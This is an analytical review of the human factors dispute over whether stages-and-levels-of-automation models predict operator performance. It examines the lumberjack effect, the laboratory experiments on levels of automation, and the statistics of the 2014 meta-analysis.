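# The 2018 dispute over whether types-and-levels-of-automation models predict human performance

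## What the models say and what it would mean for them to predict

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines that suit them. Researchers in the field describe an automated system by which mental function it takes over and to what extent. They disagree on whether such a description makes it possible to predict how people will perform with the system or only classifies designs.

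The disagreement became public in 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a critical paper by David Kaber together with a set of replies. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning, who run experiments in realistic control-room simulators, asked why design guidance remains committed to "a model of questionable predictive value" and proposed that the field consider discarding it. The model's defenders included Christopher Wickens, who had helped build it, and Mica Endsley, who had run some of the early experiments on levels of automation.

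### Levels and stages

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does, and with how much authority. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and manipulator arms, set out a ten-level scale from manual to fully automatic. Low on the scale, the machine offers a person a selection of options. Higher up, it picks one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it, and at the top it decides and acts alone. In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan recalled that the scale was a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. When critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, he replied that the report had never aimed to give any.

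The ten levels mostly concern the choice of an action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) extended the scheme to four functions, which researchers call stages (or types) of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. These follow the order in which people are thought to handle information.

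Hospital equipment illustrates all four. A monitor that alerts staff to abnormal symptoms automates the acquisition of information. A program that combines the symptoms into a diagnosis automates analysis. If the program also recommends a treatment, it automates the selection of an action. An automated infusion pump then carries out the action by delivering the drug.

Each stage has its own level of automation, and the levels can vary somewhat independently. A machine may produce a diagnosis unaided and leave the treatment entirely to the physician, or a physician may enter a diagnosis into a program that then chooses the treatment. The levels are not fully independent, because a machine with full authority to decide on an action must also be able to carry it out.

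### Degree of automation

Stages and levels give two separate answers to the question of how automated a system is. To compare whole designs, researchers combine the two into a degree of automation, which rests on three postulates. Other things being equal:

1. a higher level counts as more automation;
2. a later stage counts as more automation;
3. higher levels at a greater number of stages count as more automation.

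A design can be written as four numbers, one for each stage in order, with 0 for manual work, 1 for a low level of automation and 2 for a high one. Under the first postulate, (0, 2, 0, 0) has more automation than (0, 1, 0, 0). Under the second, (0, 0, 2, 0) has more than (0, 2, 0, 0). Under the third, (2, 2, 0, 0) has more than (1, 0, 0, 0).

The postulates do not rank a program that settles the diagnosis on its own and leaves treatment to the physician, (0, 2, 0, 0), against one that leaves the diagnosis to the physician and then lists a few possible treatments, (0, 0, 1, 0). The diagnostic program works at an earlier stage but a higher level than the treatment program.

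Adding up points does not settle which of the two programs has the higher degree of automation. Suppose someone multiplies the level at each stage by a weight for that stage and adds the results. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the diagnostic program scores 4 and the treatment program 3. With weights of 1, 2, 5 and 6, the scores are 4 and 5. Both sets of weights satisfy all three postulates, but they rank the programs in opposite orders. Choosing between them would require knowing how many levels a move to the next stage is worth, and the researchers who defined degree of automation doubt that anyone can measure that. The concept therefore ranks some pairs of designs, without measuring how far apart they are, and leaves other pairs unranked.

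### The lumberjack effect

The best-known prediction from the model takes its name from the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, put it simply: automation helps when it is correct (the tree stands) and hurts when it fails. Applied to degrees of automation, the lumberjack effect comes to four predictions about what happens as automation increases:

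1. Routine performance improves. Operator and machine together do the task better while the automation works.
2. The operator's workload falls.
3. The operator's situation awareness falls.
4. Performance after a failure gets worse. When the automation breaks down and the operator has to do the task by hand, an operator who had more automation copes less well.

Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what is happening in the system, what it means and what will happen next. Endsley divided the concept into these three parts. For a nurse running an infusion pump, it would include knowing how fast the drug is flowing, that the drug is lowering the patient's blood pressure, and roughly what the pressure will be in ten minutes. Researchers often measure situation awareness by asking operators about the state of the system during a simulated task.

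Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), use the example of a computer aid that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. While the aid works, surgeons with a more automated version should be faster and more accurate and find the work less taxing. If it errs or stops working, they should suffer more than surgeons with a less automated version.

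The proposed mechanism connects the four predictions. When a machine does more of the work, the operator has less to do, turns to other tasks and looks at the automated one less often. The operator also no longer chooses the actions, which would have made the state of the system easier to remember. As a result, the operator's awareness of the system drops. When the machine stops, the operator has lost track of the process, or is "out of the loop", and must first work out what is going on. Long reliance on the machine may also have weakened the manual skill that the operator now needs.

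Two of the four predictions are weaker tests of the theory than the others. Better routine performance would be unsurprising, since organisations seldom install automation that neither improves routine results nor saves effort. Lower workload follows almost by definition when a machine takes over part of the work, unless watching the machine becomes burdensome itself. The other two predictions are less obvious, because an operator with spare time might watch the process more closely, and a machine that analyses data well might leave its operator better informed.

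The prediction about failure is also ambiguous. Suppose that operators score 70 with a modest aid and 90 with a powerful one while the aids work, and that both groups score 50 once the aids fail. The drop is 40 points with the powerful aid and 20 with the modest one, which fits the prediction if it concerns the size of the drop. But the operators with the powerful aid do no worse than the others after the failure, and they did better before it. On the stricter reading, the score after failure must itself go down as automation increases. Wickens, Onnasch and others tested this reading in their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, and it is the one that would give a designer a reason to automate less.

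### Classifying, predicting and prescribing

Wickens's contribution to the exchange, *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), distinguishes the taxonomy, the model and the theories that underlie the concept. One can similarly distinguish the ways people use the concept, and much of the dispute depends on which use a critic or defender has in mind.

A framework can classify automated systems, for example by distinguishing a cockpit display that analyses information from one that recommends a manoeuvre. A classification works if different people put the same design in the same category and the categories mark differences that matter. No experiment on operators' performance could show the ten-level scale to be false when it is used only to classify, because the scale by itself contains no claim about performance.

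To predict human performance with the framework, someone places two designs on the scale and states, before seeing any data, which will leave operators with less awareness or a slower recovery. The framework has predictive validity only if such predictions hold for systems that were not used to build it. A real pattern in old experiments may not carry over to a different machine with more practised operators. The postulates must also be able to rank the two designs. If they cannot, results from those designs cannot count for or against the lumberjack effect.

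Prescribing means telling a designer which system to choose. Parasuraman and his co-authors offered their model for this purpose in 2000, as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. In an article published the same year, *Designing automation for human use*, Parasuraman wrote that the primary criteria should be the consequences for human performance in four areas: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (too little checking of a machine that seems reliable) and loss of skill. The secondary criteria are reliability, the risks of a wrong decision or action, and the ease of integrating the system. Prescribing therefore requires both predicting the consequences of automation and judging how much each one matters. Two designers could accept the same predictions and choose differently if one were automating an office copier and the other a reactor's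 pressure relief system.

One can consistently keep the stages and levels as a vocabulary while denying that they predict anything. But they are then harder to defend as a basis for design, because a designer can't work out from a system's name what will happen when people use it.

### What would count as a failed prediction

Each part of the lumberjack effect calls for its own comparison between a less and a more automated version of the same system.

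| Prediction as automation increases | What researchers compare | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance improves | Speed or accuracy of operator and machine together while the automation works | The more automated version brings no improvement, or makes results worse |
| Workload falls | Operators' ratings of effort, or their performance on a second task done at the same time | Operators work as hard as before, or harder |
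| Situation awareness falls | Operators' knowledge of the present and coming state of the system, before any failure | Operators know as much as before, or more |
| Performance after failure gets worse | Speed or accuracy by hand, once the automation has failed | Operators recover as well as before, or better |

A reversal is stronger evidence than a null result, because a study that finds no difference may have had too few participants to reveal one. Ruling this out requires a study large enough to detect a difference of practical importance. Wickens and colleagues add two conditions. First, the automation under study must fail. If a valve sticks while the operator's computer aid keeps working correctly, a more powerful aid may well make the trouble easier to handle, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect. Second, a study must measure both routine performance and performance after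 failure, because the effect is a trade-off between the two.

The four predictions can fail separately. If more automation worsened recovery after failure but did not reduce awareness, the trade-off in performance would remain, but lost awareness would be a doubtful explanation for it. If more automation improved routine work without reducing awareness or worsening recovery, there would be no trade-off, and the designer could adopt the extra automation.

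All of these predictions are only about direction, up or down, so they are a modest achievement even when they come true. If two designs do differ, a coin toss picks the better one half the time, and for routine performance and workload the direction is already common sense. A prediction of size rules out far more. A forecast that recovery will take 20 seconds longer with the more automated design is wrong if it takes 2 or 200 seconds longer, while a forecast that it will simply take longer is right in all three cases.

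Design decisions usually depend on size. Let *p* be the probability that the automation fails on a given occasion, *g* the gain from the more automated design when it works, and *l* the extra loss when it fails. The more automated design is worth having if

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *l*.

Suppose the automation fails once in 1,000 occasions and saves 2 seconds on each of the others, for a total of 1,998 seconds saved per failure. The designer should automate if a failure adds 10 minutes (600 seconds), but not if it adds an hour (3,600 seconds). The lumberjack effect implies only that *g* and *l* are both greater than zero, which is true in either case. The shape of the trade-off matters too, and a correct prediction of its direction is consistent with more than one shape. Recovery might stay equally good up to a certain degree of automation and only then deteriorate, in which case a designer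 can automate that far without making recovery worse. Or it might decline steadily, so that every increase in automation makes it worse.

Predicting the size of an effect requires a great deal of data. Jamieson and Skraaning quote Price's 1985 warning that methods for dividing work between people and machines presumed large quantities of human performance data that could be calibrated to the specific conditions of a new design. Price thought such data would probably never exist, and Jamieson and Skraaning, writing more than thirty years later, judged that he was right.

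## 1995 to 2013: laboratory experiments that compared levels of automation

Until about 1990, most experiments on automation compared people who had a machine's help with people who worked by hand. These experiments could show that automation leaves operators out of the loop, but not whether a modest aid does less harm than a powerful one. Testing that requires at least two automated versions of the same task. A few laboratories began running such experiments in the 1990s, and defenders of stages and levels later relied on the results.

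### A navigation task with an expert system

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions in the way a specialist might. They compared five ways of dividing the work, which Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes as follows:

- **Manual:** the person decides and acts without help.
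- **Decision support:** the program makes suggestions, and the person decides and acts.
- **Consensual artificial intelligence:** the program decides and acts, with the person's agreement.
- **Monitored artificial intelligence:** the program decides and acts, and the person can only veto.
- **Full automation:** the program decides and acts, and the person does nothing.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to navigate without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. According to Gawron, participants who had worked by hand before the failure had the highest share of correct responses, and those who had used full automation had the lowest.

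Endsley and Kiris considered several reasons why awareness might fall, including complacency and changes in the feedback operators receive. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses a route must take in the relevant facts and combine them, but someone who watches a program choose can skip that work. If this is right, a design that leaves part of the decision to the operator should preserve some awareness.

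However, the link between awareness and decision time is only a correlation. Participants under full automation also had less recent practice at making the decisions, which could have slowed them down even if they fully understood the situation.

### Ten levels in a targeting task

Endsley and Kaber (1999) used a finer scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They divided a task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Each of their ten levels assigns every function to the human, the computer or both. The functions resemble the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a year later, except that generating and selecting options both fall under a single stage there, action selection.

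| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
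| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

An earlier article by the same researchers, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), appears to describe the same experiment. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for letting them reach the centre. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy.

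Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the experimenters simulated an automation failure three times at random intervals, and the student had to work by hand for one minute each time. In the other two, they froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

Which levels produced the best routine performance depended on how the researchers measured it. Students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing (levels 2 and 3), where the computer helps carry out the human's decisions. They dealt with fewer when human and computer generated options together. When the researchers measured how many boxes reached the centre, manual control was the worst level, and the rigid system and automated decision making (levels 7 and 8) were the best.

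After a failure, students recovered faster and did more if their level of automation had kept them involved in implementation. Recovery was worse after batch processing and automated decision making, the levels at which students queued boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were focusing on boxes further down the queue and missed what was happening at that moment, including the failure.

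The awareness results contradicted the lumberjack effect. The levels differed only on the questions about what the situation meant, and students answered those better when the computer selected the options or shared in selecting them (levels 6, 8, 9 and 10) than at any other level, including manual control. Kaber and Endsley think that students who had to generate and select options as well as monitor the screen had too little time left to look at the boxes. Endsley and Kaber also found lower workload when the computer took over selection, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

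The results for automated decision making fit poorly with the theory that lost awareness causes poor recovery. Students at that level of automation were among those who understood the situation best, but also among the worst at recovering. The researchers measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so they could not check what a student knew when a failure occurred. Still, the results fit their explanation, that the students were looking ahead in the queue, better than they fit a general loss of awareness.

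### A remote robot and a simulated spacecraft

Kaber, Onal and Endsley got results much closer to the predicted pattern in *Design of automation for telerobots* (2000), which studied robots that a person controls from a distance. With more automation, routine performance tended to improve and workload to fall, while awareness and manual performance after a failure tended to get worse. Two of the three researchers had also run the targeting experiment, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain why the two experiments had different results for awareness.

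The other two experiments used versions of the same task, a simulation of a remote space capsule's life-support system. The system normally runs by itself. When a fault occurs, the operator has to identify the cause and keep cabin conditions within safe limits.

Lorenz, Di Nocera, Röttger and Parasuraman (2002) compared two aids for this task. One gave a diagnosis and recommended actions. The other also carried out the actions unless the operator vetoed them. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), operators with the more automated aid performed better manually after the automation failed completely. They had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses.

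Manzey and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the result. The more automated aid gave operators a fixed time to veto its actions, so the two groups worked under different time pressure. Participants also improved strongly with practice, which made the comparison harder to interpret.

In their own, more elaborate experiment, they trained 56 engineering students on one day and tested them on another, in sessions of four and a half hours each. Nine kinds of malfunction could occur in the capsule's oxygen and nitrogen systems. The student had to find the cause and send the right repair order, then control the affected system by hand during the 60-second repair. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

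The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 14. The first group had no aid. The second had an aid that gave a diagnosis, the third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that carried out the actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis and the plan.

The test had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. The aided groups used their aids in the next three blocks and worked by hand again in the fifth. At the end of the fourth block, the researchers added a seventh fault, for which all three aids gave a wrong diagnosis.

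| | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and list of actions | Diagnosis, list and automatic execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault with a working aid | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range with a working aid | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

While the aids worked, the predictions about routine performance and workload were well supported. Students with aids diagnosed nearly all the faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent in the group without one. Those using the most automated aid identified faults fastest and had the largest drop in workload. The shorter time with oxygen out of range is less informative, because only the most automated aid took over control of the affected system and Manzey and colleagues therefore expected it to do better on that measure.

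The evidence that using a more automated aid harmed later manual performance was much weaker. The researchers compared how well students worked by hand in the first block, before using an aid, and in the last block, after using one. The aids did not differ in their effect on the share of correct diagnoses, and students identified faults faster with practice. On the third measure, the time that oxygen spent out of range, students who had used the two less automated aids improved considerably, while those who had used the most automated aid got slightly worse. This contrast was statistically significant when the researchers combined the two less automated groups, but they call these indications weak.

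The level of automation also had no significant effect on how many students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 students with aids accepted it, whereas 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault correctly.

Manzey and colleagues review two other experiments in which wrong advice did more harm at higher degrees of automation. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied command-and-control decisions and found that wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a specific best decision. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots in icing conditions and found that inaccurate information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response.

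### The case for intermediate levels

The idea that designers should aim for the middle of the scale came largely from Endsley, Kaber and Kiris. They reasoned that full automation turns the operator into an onlooker, while manual control gives up the computer's help, so sharing the task should keep much of the benefit of automation and avoid much of the harm. Kaber and Endsley expected these advantages to carry over to foundries, nuclear power plants and petrochemical refineries, although their experimental task involved boxes on a screen.

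The claim can mean that an intermediate level gives better results than either extreme. It can also mean that such a level is a compromise, worse than full automation in routine work and worse than manual control in a failure, but acceptable in both. The navigation experiment supports only the second meaning. Its participants gave the most correct responses after working by hand, so an intermediate level did not beat both extremes on that measure.

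In the targeting experiment, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, so some intermediate levels did beat both extremes on that measure. But the fewest boxes reached the centre at levels 7 and 8, and recovery was poor after levels 3 and 8. All four levels are intermediate in the sense that human and computer share the work. Action support (level 2) best combined high output with good recovery, and it is only one step from manual control. Someone advised to choose an intermediate level could just as easily have picked batch processing (level 3), which did well in routine work and badly after a failure.

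In the spacecraft experiment, the intermediate aid had no clear advantage. Students who received a list of actions were no faster than those who received only a diagnosis. The further gain and the only sign of a drawback appeared when the aid also carried out the actions. This looks more like a threshold than a steady trade-off, but three aids are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

Endsley and Kaber found that automating the implementation stage helped people most under normal conditions, but that taking them out of implementation harmed recovery from failures. These experiments therefore give a designer who expects failures a reason to keep the operator involved in carrying out actions, which is a narrower recommendation than choosing an intermediate level of automation.

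### Why no single experiment could settle the matter

The samples were small for the number of conditions. In the targeting experiment, 30 students each completed two trials with failures. If each trial used one level, there were on average six of these 60 trials per level. Groups of 14 are better but still too small. With two such groups and the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations or more, which is a very large effect. They would need about 64 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

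A null result from such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect. In a group of 14, each student who accepts the wrong diagnosis adds 7 percentage points to the error rate, so a difference between 5 and 7 students could easily be chance. Error rates also varied widely between experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with a similar life-support task, in which 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Part of the variation came from training, since people who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to trust it blindly. Wickens, Onnasch and others later pooled 18 experiments because each had little statistical power on its own.

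Pooling the results requires a common scale, but the experimenters had used different ones. In the navigation experiment, "decision support" meant that the person carried out the decision, while in the targeting experiment it meant that the computer did. The three postulates of degree of automation, applied to the four functions in the targeting experiment, do not put its ten levels in a strict order. The computer has a larger part in generating options at level 4 than at level 3, but a smaller part in implementing them. It has a larger part in selecting at level 8 than at level 7, but a smaller part in generating. The postulates do not rank the levels in either pair, so comparing them does not test the lumberjack effect.

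Differences that look minor on a scale may also matter a great deal to the operator. The most automated aid in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues acted unless the operator objected in time, while the one used by Manzey and colleagues waited for confirmation. The Lorenz aid counts as more automated, yet operators checked its diagnoses more. Perhaps the approaching deadline made them pay attention, but the two experiments differed in other ways too, so this is a guess.

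Researchers also measured awareness in different ways. Endsley and Kaber paused the task and asked people about the state of the system. Manzey and colleagues recorded which readings students looked up before they accepted a diagnosis, how long they looked, and whether they accepted a wrong one. These measures can give conflicting results for the same person. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They would count as well informed by the information they sought, although their decision suggests they missed what it showed. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading.

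The failures differed in how predictable they were and how easy they were to notice. Three breakdowns in ten minutes are enough to make anyone expect another, whereas the wrong diagnosis in the spacecraft experiment came after a long run of correct ones. A student knows there is work to do when the automation switches off, but has to notice that a diagnosis is wrong.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, points to the "hand-over" losses in performance that arise when people assume, give up or resume manual control. Someone who has worked by hand throughout has no hand-over to make, so a comparison with manual control may partly measure the effect of switching. How long each party has been in control may also matter. Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, examined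 this along with the level of automation.

Finally, almost all of the participants were students who had learned the task for the experiment. Those in the spacecraft simulation had one day of instruction and practice, and they were still getting faster at identifying faults in the last block. The experiment found one drawback of automation, which appeared when everyone returned to manual work. Students with the less automated aids had kept controlling the oxygen system by hand throughout the three aided blocks, while the most automated aid did that work for its users. Those users therefore had less practice at the skill the researchers were measuring, and they may have performed badly because they had not fully learned it, rather than because they had lost it. Showing that automation erodes skill would take trained operators and a much longer period than two days.

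## 2014: the meta-analysis and how its numbers were made

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate experiments, usually because each is too small to settle a question alone. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published one on the degree of automation in the journal *Human Factors* in 2014. They said it confirmed the lumberjack effect fairly conclusively, and Wickens and colleagues still cited it as the basis of the effect in 2020. How strongly it supports the effect depends on how the four researchers turned 18 different experiments into a few correlations.

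### What went in

The researchers searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for reports not available from publishers. They included experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. Eighteen experiments qualified, including the navigation, targeting, telerobot and spacecraft experiments.

These experiments had measured different things, so the researchers sorted the measures into broad outcomes. Routine performance covered measures such as the time to identify a fault, the accuracy of a decision and the time a value spent out of range. Return-to-manual performance covered the same kinds of measure after the automation had failed completely. They used people's own ratings for workload and counted performance on a second task separately.

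Situation awareness was the broadest category. It included answers to questions about the state of the system, but also errors that suggested a lack of awareness, such as following an aid's wrong advice. An operator can only follow wrong advice when the aid has failed, so an experiment could count as showing a loss of awareness because people coped badly with a failure. Two of the four predictions, about awareness and about performance after a failure, therefore overlap, and the awareness scores are poor evidence that lost awareness *causes* poor performance after a failure.

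The researchers limited return-to-manual performance to cases where the automation broke down completely, which worked against their own hypothesis. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had found that wrong advice did more harm at higher degrees of automation, as had Sarter and Schroeder. Neither experiment contributed a score for return-to-manual performance or awareness.

### From measurements to ranks

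The calculation had four steps:

1. Rank the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation. Manual work gets rank 0, the least automated aid rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on.
2. Rank the same conditions by outcome. Two conditions get different ranks only if the difference between them is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Otherwise they tie.
3. Calculate Kendall's tau, the correlation between the two rankings, for each experiment.
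4. Average the taus for each outcome and use a one-tailed t test to see whether the average differs from zero in the predicted direction.

When an experiment had several measures of one outcome, the researchers merged them into a single ranking. One researcher ranked the degrees of automation, and two others checked the ranks.

Most meta-analyses average effect sizes, such as the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Onnasch and her co-authors explained that the original articles rarely reported effect sizes, so requiring them would have excluded many experiments. They could have estimated some from the published test statistics, but a statistic for an overall difference among several conditions does not show whether the conditions fall in the predicted order. Tau measures order and does not assume equal steps between degrees of automation.

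Designs can be ranked by degree of automation only if the three postulates determine their order. The researchers wrote that none of the 18 experiments compared a higher level of automation at an earlier stage with a lower level at a later stage. But the targeting experiment did, for example with batch processing and shared control, so ranking all ten of its levels requires an extra assumption.

### A worked example

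To calculate tau, take every pair of conditions in an experiment. Let *P* be the number of pairs, *C* the number in which the more automated condition has the higher outcome, *D* the number in which it has the lower outcome, and *T* the number that tie on the outcome. Then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P* × (*P* − *T*)).

Suppose an experiment compares three aids and only the most automated one gives significantly better results than the others. The ranks for automation are 1, 2 and 3. The ranks for the outcome are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, because the two lower aids share ranks 1 and 2. Of the three pairs, two run in the predicted order and one ties, so

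τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) = 2/√6 = .816.

The spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows the opposite for return-to-manual performance. Only the students who had used the most automated aid failed to improve at controlling the oxygen system by hand. The meta-analysis scores the experiment at −.816, which looks like a strong correlation, but Manzey and colleagues called the evidence weak.

With only two conditions there is a single pair, so tau can only be −1, 0 or +1. A significant difference of two seconds and a significant difference of two minutes both score 1. (When every condition ties, the formula divides zero by zero, and the researchers entered 0.)

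Because ranks depend on significance, tau also depends on the number of participants. If the true effects of two aids differ by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 14 people per group will find a significant difference about a quarter of the time, and one with 64 per group will find it about four times in five. Over many repetitions, the average tau would be roughly .25 in the small experiments and .8 in the large ones, although the aids are the same. The researchers acknowledged that this coarse coding may have made them underestimate the trends.

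Giving manual work rank 0 also means that the benefit of having any aid can count as an effect of the degree of automation. Suppose an experiment has a manual group and three groups whose aids differ in degree of automation, and the aided groups perform equally well and better than the manual group. Three of the six pairs of groups are in the predicted order and three tie, so tau is 3/√18 = .707, even though the experiment found no difference between more and less automated aids.

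This may have happened in the spacecraft experiment, which has an awareness score of −.707. Students who worked by hand did far better than those with aids on the fault that the aids misdiagnosed, and the three aids did not differ significantly. The formula gives exactly −.707 if the manual group ranks first and the aided groups tie. But it gives the same figure if the most automated group ranks last and the other three tie, and the researchers published only the taus, so the match does not prove which ranks they used.

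Jamieson and Skraaning wrote in 2018 that they had "lingering questions" about whether the ranking method could support conclusions about the effects of automation. They did not explain the questions, and they used the same method to score their own experiment.

### The results

The table shows the number of experiments that contributed to each outcome and the direction of their scores. The original table's return-to-manual column includes one score of .025, which counts here as no clear change.

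| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Rises | No clear change | Falls | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | .51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −.34 |
| Workload (ratings) | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −.29 |
| Second task, routine | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | .29 |
| Second task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

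All four main averages have the predicted sign. Routine performance has the clearest pattern, which is also the least surprising one.

The evidence on return-to-manual performance is weaker. Half as many experiments measured it, and four of the nine found no deterioration. The researchers mentioned the five negative scores and three that showed no effect. The ninth score was positive, at .333, and came from one of two articles that Lorenz and his co-authors published in 2002. The score from the other was −.333.

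As further evidence of a trade-off, the researchers reported that in eight of the nine experiments with both routine performance and performance after a breakdown, automation had a higher tau with routine performance. In the ninth, both taus were zero. The table supports only seven out of eight, because the navigation experiment has no score for routine performance.

The comparison is also easy to pass. The targeting experiment passes with .637 for routine work and .025 after a failure, and one of the Lorenz articles passes with .816 and .333. People with more automation did no worse after the failure in either case. These experiments fit only the weaker reading of the failure prediction, which concerns the size of the drop. Support for the stricter reading, which concerns the score after the failure, depends on the average of −.34.

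Onnasch and her co-authors linked poor recovery with lost awareness by pointing out that the two experiments with the largest trade-offs in performance, on the spacecraft and the telerobot, also had fairly strong declines in awareness. They asked readers to treat the link with caution because it lacked statistical power. Seven experiments have scores for both return-to-manual performance and awareness. The ordinary correlation calculated from these scores is .67, which would not be significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-tailed test. The experiment with the worst return-to-manual score, −1, had an awareness score of 0.

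### Checking the tests

A t test compares an average with how much it could vary by chance. The result is significant if t goes beyond a critical value, which depends on the number of experiments and the chosen threshold. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true average were zero. In a one-tailed test, only results in the predicted direction count as extreme.

Averaging the individual taus in the published table reproduces all four main averages, and recalculating the t values from the table reproduces those too. The published critical values and some of the p-values do not match the recalculated ones.

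| Outcome | t | Critical value in the article | Critical value at 5 per cent | p in the article | p recalculated from t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 4.027 | 1.341 | 1.753 | .0005 | below .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | −2.176 | −1.397 | −1.860 | .031 | .031 |
| Workload (ratings) | −1.284 | −1.363 | −1.796 | .056 | .11 |
| Situation awareness | −1.809 | −1.372 | −1.812 | .049 | .050 |

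The critical values in the article are for a one-tailed test at 10 per cent, twice the usual threshold. The results for routine and return-to-manual performance are also significant at 5 per cent. The awareness result falls short of significance at that level by 0.003, which makes it borderline but is too small a gap to change anyone's view of the evidence.

The workload result is not significant even at the 10 per cent level. With 12 experiments, the test has 11 degrees of freedom, so a t of −1.284 gives a p of about .11, not .056. The researchers had described the trend as weak and called for more research because results differed between experiments. But their summary of key points listed lower workload as a benefit of more automation, and in 2020 Wickens and colleagues repeated this as something the meta-analysis had established.

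The targeting experiment's workload score of +.804 is puzzling. It means that more automation went with more workload, but Endsley and Kaber had reported lower workload when the computer took over the selection of options, which it does at the three highest of their ten levels. If the sign is a mistake and the score should be −.804, the average becomes −.38 and t becomes −2.25, with a one-tailed p of about .02, and the workload prediction, which otherwise fails the test, passes it. Only the original ranks could show whether the sign is a mistake.

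The return-to-manual result is similarly fragile. Removing any one of the four most negative experiments leaves the average negative but no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. A two-tailed test of all nine experiments gives a p-value of about .06. A one-tailed test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, but some of the experiments they pooled had already suggested that more automation could help people recover.

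The t test also assumes that the nine scores are independent. Four come from experiments by Endsley, Kaber and their co-authors, and another four from the teams of Lorenz and Manzey. If experiments from the same team tend to give similar results because they share tasks or procedures, the nine scores contain less information than nine independent scores would.

### The proposed boundary

The most specific claim in the meta-analysis is about where on the scale automation becomes risky. Onnasch and her co-authors suspected that this happens when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. Someone who receives a diagnosis still has to decide what to do, and so benefits from the generation effect, which is people's tendency to remember material better if they have produced it themselves.

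To examine this, the researchers looked at the six experiments that varied the degree of automation across the boundary. They reported an average tau of .68 for routine performance, compared with .51 in the full set. For return-to-manual performance, the average was −.90, compared with −.34. They presented the boundary as the most promising explanation of their results and as a more exact replacement for the advice to choose intermediate levels.

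Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Their scores were −.816 and −1, which average −.91, so the reported −.90 summarises just two numbers. The six routine scores average about .74 rather than the reported .68, a difference that slightly favours the researchers' claim.

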